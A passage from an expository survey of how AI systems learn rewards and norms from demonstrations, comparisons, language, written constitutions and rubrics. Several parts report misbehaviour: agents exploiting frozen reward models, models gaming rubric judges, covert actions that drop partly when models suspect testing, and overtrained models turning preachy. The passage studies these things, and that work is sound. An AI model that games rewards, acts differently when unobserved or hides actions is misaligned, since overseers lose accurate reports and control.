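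A demonstration would also help. If the nurse knows the risk and takes the slow route, she shows that it is worth at least 6. No number of error-free comparisons between single trips could have shown this, so the proof that comparisons include everything a demonstration conveys doesn't hold when outcomes depend on chance. This supports the strong version of the claim only slightly, because the nurse could convey the same thing if asked to compare the slow route with a fast route that has a 40% risk of waking the patient. Comparisons between such gambles reveal the relative sizes of rewards as well as their order.

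Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two channels leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each can reveal some difference that the other misses. They add that most channels seem to miss similar differences within a single environment, and that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity further. Larian and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from different assumptions.

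### Missing features and imperfect teachers

The grey-cell example worked because the robot correctly assumed that only colour mattered. Suppose instead that the nurse avoids the grey cell only when a doctor is examining the patient beside it. She takes the six-cell detour on those days, which implies $g\le -3$, and crosses on other days, which implies $g\ge -3$. A robot that records only colours would infer that $g$ is exactly −3. It would then rate the two routes equally and might cross the grey cell during an examination. Comparisons that don't show the doctor would lead to the same answer. If the nurse mentioned the doctor, the robot would have a reason to look for the missing feature, but none of these proofs measures that benefit. The proofs also don't cover goals like the two-room norm, which no memoryless reward can express.

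The assumption of a faultless teacher is harder to replace. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows exactly what a person will do in every situation but not how well the person plans. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases. They show that for any reward function and any behavior, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

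The nurse who goes round the grey cell may dislike grey cells and plan well, love them and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and walk that way out of habit. The formula for reward-rational choice has the same ambiguity because it depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. If both change sign, every probability stays the same, so a person who reliably picks the worst option under the reversed reward acts exactly like one who reliably picks the best under the real reward.

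Observing the teacher in more environments doesn't solve this, because the two explanations predict the same behavior in every environment. Adding more channels doesn't help either if the reversal applies to all of them. The nurse's comparisons and instructions would then be reversed in the same way as her walks.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation that the nurse wants nothing and just follows her habits is close to the simplest possible.

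They argue that a sensible account of a person would be longer because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it occurs. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove this part of their case, and the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language.

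Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable conduct. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Setting $\beta$ above zero is one such assumption, and it is enough to rule out the reversed nurse. The robot can therefore still learn from people in practice, but the theorem means that its conclusions are only as accurate as its designer's model of the teacher.

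Even a reasonable model can fail badly if people's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose grey cells are worth −1 to the nurse, like any others, but she takes the detour every morning out of habit. With $\beta=1$, each walk multiplies by 7.4 the robot's odds that grey cells are worth −5 rather than −1. If the odds start even, they reach about 485 million to one after ten mornings. The formula treats mistakes as independent, so the robot counts one habit as ten separate pieces of evidence.

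Asking the nurse to compare two routes on a screen could correct this error, because her walking habit may not affect her judgment there. She picks the short route. But if the robot gives this answer the same weight as one of her walks, the odds still favour the wrong value by about 66 million to one. The second channel corrects the error only if the robot also accounts for the possibility that her walks share a cause, or gives more weight to her answers on the screen.

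## Six feedback types tested singly and together

Two feedback channels can serve different purposes in the same training run. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Each program learned a starting policy from demonstrations, then improved it using a reward model trained on comparisons.

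An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game, and the program learned to imitate them. It then played by itself while an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play. The researchers fitted the reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained the program to earn more predicted reward while still favouring the demonstrator's moves. Playing, comparing and refitting continued until the annotator had made up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the annotator was itself a program, which preferred whichever clip scored more points in the game.

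### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

The researchers list approximate scores for six of the games, with and without demonstrations, using all 6,800 comparisons. In the last column, the reward model also learned from automatic comparisons, which ranked clips of the demonstrator above clips of the program's early play.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Both channels |
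|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations clearly helped in Q\*bert, made little difference in most of the other games, and hurt performance in Enduro. The demonstrator played Enduro rather badly, and a program that kept imitating him ended up doing worse than one trained without his demonstrations.

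The other three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, require long exploration before a player earns any points. With comparisons alone, the program made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. With comparisons and demonstrations together, it reached about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. Most clips of a beginner playing such games show no progress, so the annotator has no reason to prefer one over another. The demonstrations took the program to parts of the games where comparisons were useful.

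According to the paper's results section, the combination also beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, although the abstract reports only seven wins. In six games, about 1,100 comparisons were enough. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged what the program had learned by imitation, unless the researchers added the automatic ones.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At the paper's rate of 750 an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours, while the five recorded rounds of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes. Most of these results support the weak version of the claim that one channel is not enough. Even where comparisons alone failed, the cause was poor exploration, which a better supply of clips might also have solved.

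### When the corrections stop

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new programs on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs did much worse, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They found behaviour the reward model overrated, so their predicted reward rose while their real score fell sharply.

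The original programs had also found such loopholes, but only temporarily. Once a program began to exploit one, the annotator saw clips of the exploit in the comparisons and rejected them, and the next version of the reward model closed the loophole. In these games, protection against exploitation depended on continued feedback during training, and the frozen reward models were not safe even though they had learned from two channels.

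The researchers also hired contractors to make the comparisons in place of the program. The contractors' comparisons produced better results than the program's only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game they also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart.

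### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

In the Atari experiments, demonstrations mainly shaped the policy and comparisons shaped the reward. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, used both kinds of feedback to estimate the same reward. They assumed this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's height and its distance from an obstacle. The robot first uses the formula for reward-rational choice to estimate which weights are likely, given the demonstrations. It then shows the person two paths at a time, asks which is better and updates its estimate after each answer.

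The robot picks the question for which its own uncertainty about the answer most exceeds the person's expected uncertainty. Suppose the ward robot asks whether it should stop 100 or 101 centimetres from the bed. It can't predict the answer, so its uncertainty is one bit. But the nurse can hardly tell the difference and answers almost at random, so her uncertainty is also about one bit, and the robot learns almost nothing. If it instead asks whether to stop at the door or at the bed, and has no idea which she wants, she knows at once and her answer gives it a full bit of information. An earlier method considered only whether the robot could predict the answer, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method rates a choice between two identical paths as a perfect question. People who tried both kinds of question found the new ones easier.

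The researchers also prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can ask better questions after seeing one. The proof assumes that the teacher would demonstrate the same thing either way. However, a nurse who has just watched the robot fail to knock might choose to demonstrate knocking, and that late demonstration could be more informative than an early one.

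In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning with the arm, although it was still better than starting with none. Good demonstrations are harder to give with an arm, and the poorer ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

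Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these numbers because, with a simulated teacher, the two methods worked about equally well at those amounts. The participants rated the robot taught by the mixed method as better at the task, and more of them wanted to use it again. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. Some robots that had learned only from demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding the block that they didn't reach for the goal even when it was closer.

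People did not find the mixed method easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each question. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so the advantage may come mainly from replacing bad demonstrations with comparisons rather than from combining the two.

### Six channels from one known reward

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* widened the test to six channels. The researchers used ten simulated environments, each with a known reward: three driving tasks, a robot arm that sweeps an object into place, and six bodies that learn to walk, run, hop or swim. They trained expert programs on these rewards, then collected stretches of up to 50 steps from different stages of their training to include both clumsy and skilled behaviour. From these they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, and they repeated the process to get five separate datasets.

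| Type | How the researchers simulated it | What the reward model learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | They sorted stretches into ten equal bands by total reward and scored them 1 to 10 | To predict the score |
| Comparison | The stretch with more reward won, and they dropped near-ties | To rank the winner higher |
| Demonstration | The best expert acted from a saved starting point | To rank the expert above random behaviour |
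| Correction | The best expert redid a given stretch, and they kept the result only if it was better | To rank the new version above the old one |
| Description | They grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave the average reward of each | To predict that average |
| Descriptive preference | Of two clusters, the one with the higher average won | To rank that cluster higher |

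The six types need only two kinds of training. For ratings and descriptions, the reward model $\hat r$ minimises the squared error, averaged over the data,

$$\Big(v-\sum_{s\in\xi}\hat r(s)\Big)^2,$$

where $v$ is the number given and the sum runs over the steps that it refers to. The other four types all say that one thing is better than another, so the model maximises the Bradley–Terry probability of those rankings. New programs then learned to act by maximising the predicted reward, and the researchers measured how much true reward they earned.

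All six feedback types could work. In three environments, some of them produced programs as good as the experts, but in others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", all fell well short. Other types matched or beat comparisons, which challenges the common assumption that comparisons are the best feedback to collect. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, though demonstrations did best in the swimmer. But when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons lost relatively little performance, while ratings and descriptions lost more. The researchers caution that their way of reducing the data may have disadvantaged those two types.

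The success of descriptions is less surprising given how much information a simulated one contains. A comparison of two 50-step stretches gives at most one bit, and the model has to work out which steps were responsible. A description gives the average true reward for one small region of situations and actions, so ten thousand of them nearly specify the reward function. No nurse could supply that many numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

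They also tested how well each feedback type tolerates errors. They added random noise to the underlying rewards and regenerated the feedback, so a comparison flipped whenever the noise reversed the order of the two stretches being compared. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded situations and actions instead. Descriptions were the most robust, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect the noise kept the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar stretches.

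How closely a reward model matched the true reward was a poor guide to behaviour. In the humanoid task, programs came near expert level with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward, particularly those trained on demonstrations, while in the ant task well-correlated models produced poor walkers. Two rewards can differ greatly and still favour the same policy. A model can also be right about most of the data but overrate a few situations, which the program then seeks out, as happened with the frozen Atari models. A designer would therefore have to test the robot's behaviour as well as the accuracy of its reward model.

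### Averaging the six reward models

The researchers combined the feedback types by training one reward model on each and averaging the six predictions. In the "half-cheetah" running task, this matched the best single type and clearly beat the average of the single types. In the two-legged walker task, it only matched that average or fell below it. A second version, which gave more weight to predictions that seemed more certain, also failed in some cases.

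The average matched the best single type, but it used six times as much feedback: six datasets of 10,000 items each, while every single-type model used one. Averaging therefore helps a designer who doesn't know in advance which type will be best, but the result doesn't show that the other types supplied information that the best one lacked.

Averaging can fail for several reasons. One is scale, because a model whose predictions run from 0 to 100 will dominate one whose predictions run from 0 to 1. The researchers guarded against this by subtracting each model's running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, so differences in overall scale can't by themselves explain the walker result. But when a model's predictions barely differ across the situations a program currently visits, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies random differences.

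Errors also may not cancel out. Suppose four models rate announcing at 0.5 and barging in at 0, while the other two make the same mistake, rating announcing at 0 and barging in at 1.5. The averages are 0.33 for announcing and 0.5 for barging in, so the robot barges in even though four of the six models were right.

Weighting by certainty helps only if certainty goes with accuracy. The researchers estimated it from the spread of predictions within each model, which contains four partly overlapping submodels, and divided each prediction by that spread. Suppose one model wrongly rates barging in at +1 with a spread of 0.1, and another correctly rates it at −1 with a spread of 0.3. The weighted average is

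$$\frac{1/0.1-1/0.3}{1/0.1+1/0.3}=0.5.$$

The submodels learned from the same kind of feedback, so they can easily agree on the same mistake. The researchers say this kind of poor calibration may limit their method.

Earlier trials with the half-cheetah combined two to four types, with feedback on single steps. Corrections were the weakest type in these trials. Every pair without them did better than either of its members alone, and adding them generally made combinations worse. This is better evidence that channels can complement each other than the average of all six, but it comes from one environment and four training runs. It also suggests that a designer needs a way to find out which channel to leave out.

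Averaging separately trained reward models is also a crude way to combine evidence. In the earlier pharmacy example, a demonstration showed that a grey cell was worth at most −3, and a comparison showed that it was worth at least −9. A model trained only on the demonstration might assign the cell −20, and one trained only on the comparison might assign it 0. Each value fits the evidence behind it, but their average of −10 contradicts the comparison. A single model trained on both would have to assign a value between −9 and −3. Mehta and Losey (2022) trained a single reward model this way on two or three types of feedback, according to the review of earlier work in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*.

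### How far to trust each channel

A single model still needs an estimate of how reliable each channel is, which $\beta$ represents in the formula for reward-rational choice. Suppose the nurse takes the wrong one of two routes 40% of the time when she steers the ward robot with a joystick, but picks the wrong one on a screen only 5% of the time. She gives three demonstrations, all on the wrong route, and picks the right route in two comparisons.

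If the robot sets $\beta=1$ for everything and the routes differ by 2 points, it assumes an error rate of 12% for both channels. Each answer then shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4, so the three demonstrations outweigh the two comparisons and the robot favours the wrong route by 7.4 to 1. With the correct error rates, the same feedback leads the robot to favour the right route by about 107 to 1, because each demonstration shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5 and each comparison by a factor of 19.

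In a 2023 paper, Ghosal and colleagues studied how the assumed level of human rationality affects learning from several types of feedback. Unless they stated otherwise, Bıyık and colleagues set this level, $\beta$, to 0.02 for demonstrations, while their standard formula for comparisons amounts to a $\beta$ of 1. They chose these values themselves, and a value that suits a practised operator may be far too high for someone using the controls for the first time. The ward robot would have to estimate each nurse's reliability in each channel, for example by occasionally repeating a question or asking one with a known answer.

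### Several channels with real users

People seem to teach better with more ways to respond. In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025), 33 people with no experience of the robot taught its arm to play minigolf. Fifteen could only compare two swings at a time, liking one, both or neither. The other 18 could also mark a swing as a model to follow or as one to avoid, demonstrate a swing by moving the arm, change its speed, make it explore more or less, and save a good swing to return to later. Everyone taught for 40 rounds of two swings each.

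The robots in the first group holed the ball a median of 5 times out of 80, compared with 26.5 times in the second. The difference was statistically significant and large. In a random pairing of one person from each group, the person with more options would have the better robot about five times out of six. The first hit also came sooner in the second group, after about 18 swings on average instead of 35, but this difference could be due to chance. The second group was also more satisfied, averaging 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

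Part of this gain probably has little to do with teaching channels in the sense used here. The speed control changed the swing directly, and the exploration control changed how the robot searched. These were the only two extras whose use correlated with more hits, and both correlations were weak. People most liked marking a swing as a model, but this had no measurable link to success. Only two people completed a demonstration, so the study can't show what demonstrations added. It does show that a richer set of controls need not overwhelm beginners. Because people received all the extras together, finding out which ones made the difference would require separate groups with one extra each.

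### What a known reward leaves untested

All six channels in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* derive from the same reward. The ratings and descriptions came directly from it, and the demonstrations and corrections came from experts trained on it. Apart from noise and the experts' shortcomings, the channels were therefore consistent about what was good. A hospital's written rules, its nurses' habits and its patients' ratings may conflict, as combined signals did in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a deployed system. A simulation with one hidden reward can't show which signal a learner should follow when signals conflict.

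Simulated feedback also can't show what people would leave out. The simulated descriptions covered every kind of situation in the data, including any that people wouldn't think to mention. A nurse might describe the rule about knocking but not the one about reading charts aloud, because it wouldn't occur to her that a robot might do that. Her mistakes would also differ from the simulated noise, which was added to each cluster separately. If she wrongly says that patients don't mind visits at night, the error applies to every room, so her descriptions may not be as robust as the simulated ones.

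A known reward also guarantees that a suitable reward exists, so the two-room norm could never have come up in these tests.

When contractors in the Atari study marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues could call the resulting reward model misaligned because it did not match the game's score. But the contractors may have taught exactly what they meant, that a good player stays alive. A norm has no built-in score, so a researcher who finds that a robot's reward model does not match the nurses' judgments can only ask more people what they expect of the robot.

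## Norms taught in words

People would answer that question in words, and a robot that understands language could learn directly from their answers. What it learns depends on whether they give an instruction or a description.

### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each kind of sentence helps a learner more, then tested whether people choose the more helpful kind. In their game, a guide advises tourists who pick mushrooms. The mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, which determine their value. Green adds 2 points and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red colour and plain texture don't affect the score. The guide sees the first patch of three mushrooms, but the tourist may go on to other patches alone.

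An instruction names one kind of mushroom to take. If a later patch doesn't contain that kind, the tourist picks at random. A description gives the value of one colour or texture, and the tourist can use it in every patch. If the tourist visits $H$ patches in all, a message $u$ is worth

$$U(u)=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

points per patch, where the first term covers the patch in view and the second an average unseen one.

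Suppose the patch in view holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a plain red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). Under the paper's assumptions, three possible messages would earn the tourist these totals:

| Patches visited | "Take the spotted red one" | "Blue is worth −2" | "Green is worth +2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.38 | 3.83 |

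The instruction earns the full point in the first patch, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom, so it adds an average of only 0.25 points in each. The warning about blue leaves the tourist to guess between the two reds, but it helps wherever blue mushrooms grow. The fact about green is the most useful of the three wherever green mushrooms grow, but it doesn't help in other patches. As the number of patches grew, the researchers' simulated guide switched from talking about the mushroom at hand to talking about a colour that wasn't in view.

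The ward robot is in the same position as the tourist. If the nurse will also be at the next crossing, "go left" is the best thing she can say at this one. On a night shift without her, "patients' sleep matters more than speed" would help the robot in situations she never thought of. A rule such as "announce yourself before you go in with medication" falls between the two, because it covers every medication visit but not deliveries of clean linen.

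Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people as guides and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches, by choosing from nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to the rest. Nearly all the guides used both (93 according to the appendix, 96 according to the main text).

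The researchers then compared ways of interpreting the 2,772 messages. A learner that took them literally would earn an average of 0.79 points in an unseen patch, compared with 0.94 for one that also inferred why the guide had picked each message. This second learner assumed that a guide who gave an instruction was thinking only of the patch in view, and used the instruction to infer what the guide values. All of the gain came from instructions, which became worth 0.42 points more on average. Descriptions became worth 0.07 points less because the learner expected guides to exaggerate, for example by saying that spots were worth +2, but people nearly always told the truth.

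Sumers and colleagues also let simulated learners combine a guide's message with their own trial and error. Over 25 picks, a learner with no message scored 12.1 points less than perfect choices would have, and one that reasoned about the message scored 9.6 points less.

The game made words easy to use. Guides could send only one message, the learner already knew what every word meant, and a description could mention only one feature at a time. Such descriptions can't convey the two-room norm, in which knocking is right only if the robot also knocks next door. The researchers suggest that instructions may be better for preferences like that.

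### Telling and showing

People who can type freely aren't limited to single features. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people to play a game with eight kinds of object, which were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Each kind was worth +1 or −1. In each of ten rounds, only the learner could move, and only the teacher could see the values. After each round, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the round themselves as the learner watched. At the end, the learner gave the value of each kind of object.

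The first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, used rules at three levels of difficulty. The easiest rules depended on one feature, for example "pink is good". A harder rule was "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". A teacher could express this rule in a short sentence, but no list of values for colours and fills can express it, for the same reason that no memoryless reward can express the two-room norm.

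Learners who received messages did better than those who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rule got harder. The researchers' regression implies that message learners had about 1.2 times the odds of getting an object right under the easiest rule, and about 3.6 times under the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this was weak. A nurse who only demonstrates might teach the robot "always knock" when she means "knock unless the patient has called for help".

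The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why telling worked. Half the teachers could see where the good objects were but not their colours, shapes or fills. Those teaching in words had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations, because most of those teachers just collected as many points as they could. This was easy for the teachers, but it left learners with the hard task of working out the rule themselves.

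Teaching in words therefore depends on categories that the teacher and learner share. A nurse who knows the forbidden rooms only by number can still lead the robot past them, and the robot may notice a yellow sign on each door that she no longer sees. The earlier study *Show or Tell?* (2020) also found demonstrations more robust when the teacher and learner perceive different things. Many of the teachers who used chat in that study named the most valuable objects immediately and mentioned the worthless ones later or not at all. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), simulated agents that invented their own signals taught easy tasks better by demonstration and hard ones better by language.

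### Turning sentences into rules

An early approach translated each sentence into an explicit rule. Olson and Forbus's program looks for a behaviour, a place, and a word for how acceptable or how common the behaviour is. It takes "should" and "must" to mean that the behaviour is obligatory, "can" and "may" to mean that it is optional, and "should not" to mean that it is prohibited. It treats "often" and "rarely" only as evidence of how common the behaviour is.

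When sentences disagree, Olson and Forbus's program combines them. For each one, it assigns 0.9 of its belief to the sentence's reading and leaves 0.1 undecided. In their example, a bus driver says that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say that one should not, a stranger says that one should, and a sign says that one can. The combined result is about 0.48 for "optional", 0.48 for "forbidden" and 0.04 for "obligatory". Almost no belief is left undecided, but the result still doesn't settle whether passengers may eat. The program gives the driver and the stranger equal weight, though a person would probably trust the driver more. Olson and Forbus designed its records so that later versions could give sources different weights.

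The program was tested on 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It found all 100 norms and wrongly detected a norm in only four of the other sentences. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had been taught. These questions tested whether the program had understood and stored the sentences. A robot would also have to recognise the situations in which the norms apply.

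A robot can need more than a stated norm to know where the norm applies. In *That's Mine!* (2019), Tan, Brawer and Scassellati taught a robot norms about property, such as not throwing away what belongs to someone else. The robot could adopt a rule as soon as a person stated it, or generalise one from particular things it was allowed or forbidden to do. But it could not apply the rule until it knew who owned what, which it learned partly from people's objections. If a person objected when it picked up a cup, it could infer that the cup had an owner.

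### Constitutional AI

Large language models made hand-written translation rules unnecessary, because the models can read a principle and apply it to an answer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this ability in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to try to train a harmless model without asking people to label harmful answers.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it might recommend an app. They then showed the model its own answer along with one of 16 short written principles, and asked it to explain what was harmful about the answer and rewrite it in light of that criticism. They repeated these steps several times, drawing a principle at random each time. Then they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, which served as demonstrations that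 no person had written.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and another model estimated which answer better fitted a given principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and on human comparisons about helpfulness, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. People therefore taught harmlessness through a page of written principles but still taught helpfulness by comparing answers.

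Written principles also made mistakes easier to correct. When the researchers trained too long, the model became preachy and added stock reassurances to its answers. They could partly counter this by rewriting the principles to favour less accusatory answers, whereas a team that relied on human labels would have had to collect new labels.

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes how developers have since moved from human judges towards model judges, which are cheaper and easier to scale. It also lists model judges' known biases towards longer answers, answers from their own model family and whichever answer comes first. A model judge can therefore reward length even when the principle it is applying doesn't mention it.

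### Deliberative alignment

A model trained only on answers and scores that reflect a set of principles never has to know the principles themselves. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI instead taught a model to recall a written specification and reason about it before answering.

The researchers first gave a model the relevant part of the specification and had it reason through a request, citing the rules that applied. A second model, also given the specification, filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the specification from the requests and fine-tuned the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it had to learn the specification's content. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge with access to the specification.

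In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, applied the method to covert behaviour. Their specification required models not to deceive people or secretly withhold or distort relevant information, and to report conflicts between their instructions openly. In tests on situations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

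These are large drops, but some serious failures remained. The trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert behaviour less likely. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is checking. Comparing rates before and after training also cannot separate the effect of the written text from that of the worked examples and rewards used in the same training.

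### Rules with reasons

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer than the 16 principles and consists largely of explanation. In it, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic therefore sets only a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and tries to give reasons for the rest of its guidance.

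Anthropic also argues that a rule taught without a reason can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and apply that lesson in unrelated conversations. Explaining the reason for the behaviour makes this less likely, because it clarifies which of several possible lessons the model should draw.

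The mushroom game supports part of this argument, since descriptions helped most when a learner would face new situations alone. But each description in the game just assigned a number to a colour. An instruction like "Care about the person's long-term wellbeing" leaves far more to interpretation, and two models could apply it differently while both following a valid reading of it. The constitution sets out Anthropic's reasoning but contains no measurement of how much the explanations help.

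A written constitution doesn't replace training. Anthropic describes using Claude to produce training material from its constitution, including example answers and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic's staff write the constitution, but much of it reaches the model through these examples and rankings.

### Checklists compared with a single score

Experiments with rubrics measure more directly what written criteria add. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge can check one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions in two ways. In one, a judge model gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10. In the other, the judge also had a rubric for that question.

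One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. Two are essential, namely using the formula and recommending the safe dose. Others ask for an explanation of the partial dose or warn against overcorrection. In one version of the method, the reward is the share of weighted criteria that the answer meets,

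$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_j$ are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed mistake. An answer that applied the formula to the patient's data correctly and then recommended all 780 units at once would still earn about a third of the available points. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one overall score from 1 to 10.

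The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. In the most informative comparison, the researchers trained the model on about 3,500 medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

| What the model learned from | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
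| A single score | 23.9% |
| A single score from a judge who also saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics raised the result by about 8 points without a reference answer and by about 4 points with one. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. The whole gain can't come from the rubric writer knowing more than the judge, because in a similar run the judge model wrote the rubrics itself and the result was still 32.7%. Writing the criteria down first seems to have made its judgements more useful.

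In all the rubric conditions in this table, the judge gave one overall score. The learner therefore received a single number as its reward, as it did without a rubric, and the experiment compares two ways of producing that number. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that checklist methods often combine their criteria into a single score, and proposes comparing answers with each other before doing so.

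HealthBench also grades with a rubric, which may favour models trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues therefore also tested the models on multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics still beat the single score there, but only by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on the full HealthBench.

### What a checklist leaves out

A model can learn to satisfy a checklist without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the model's newly earned rubric credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

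The judges repeatedly gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but they fell into these categories in nearly the same proportions as the weak judge's. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, although their study doesn't show how often their model exploited the judge's mistakes.

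A second problem occurred even with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Completeness improved by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the content of the rubrics is the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model met more of the criteria for including things and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding them. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they trained each model only once. The panel consisted of language models, so physicians might have judged the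 answers differently.

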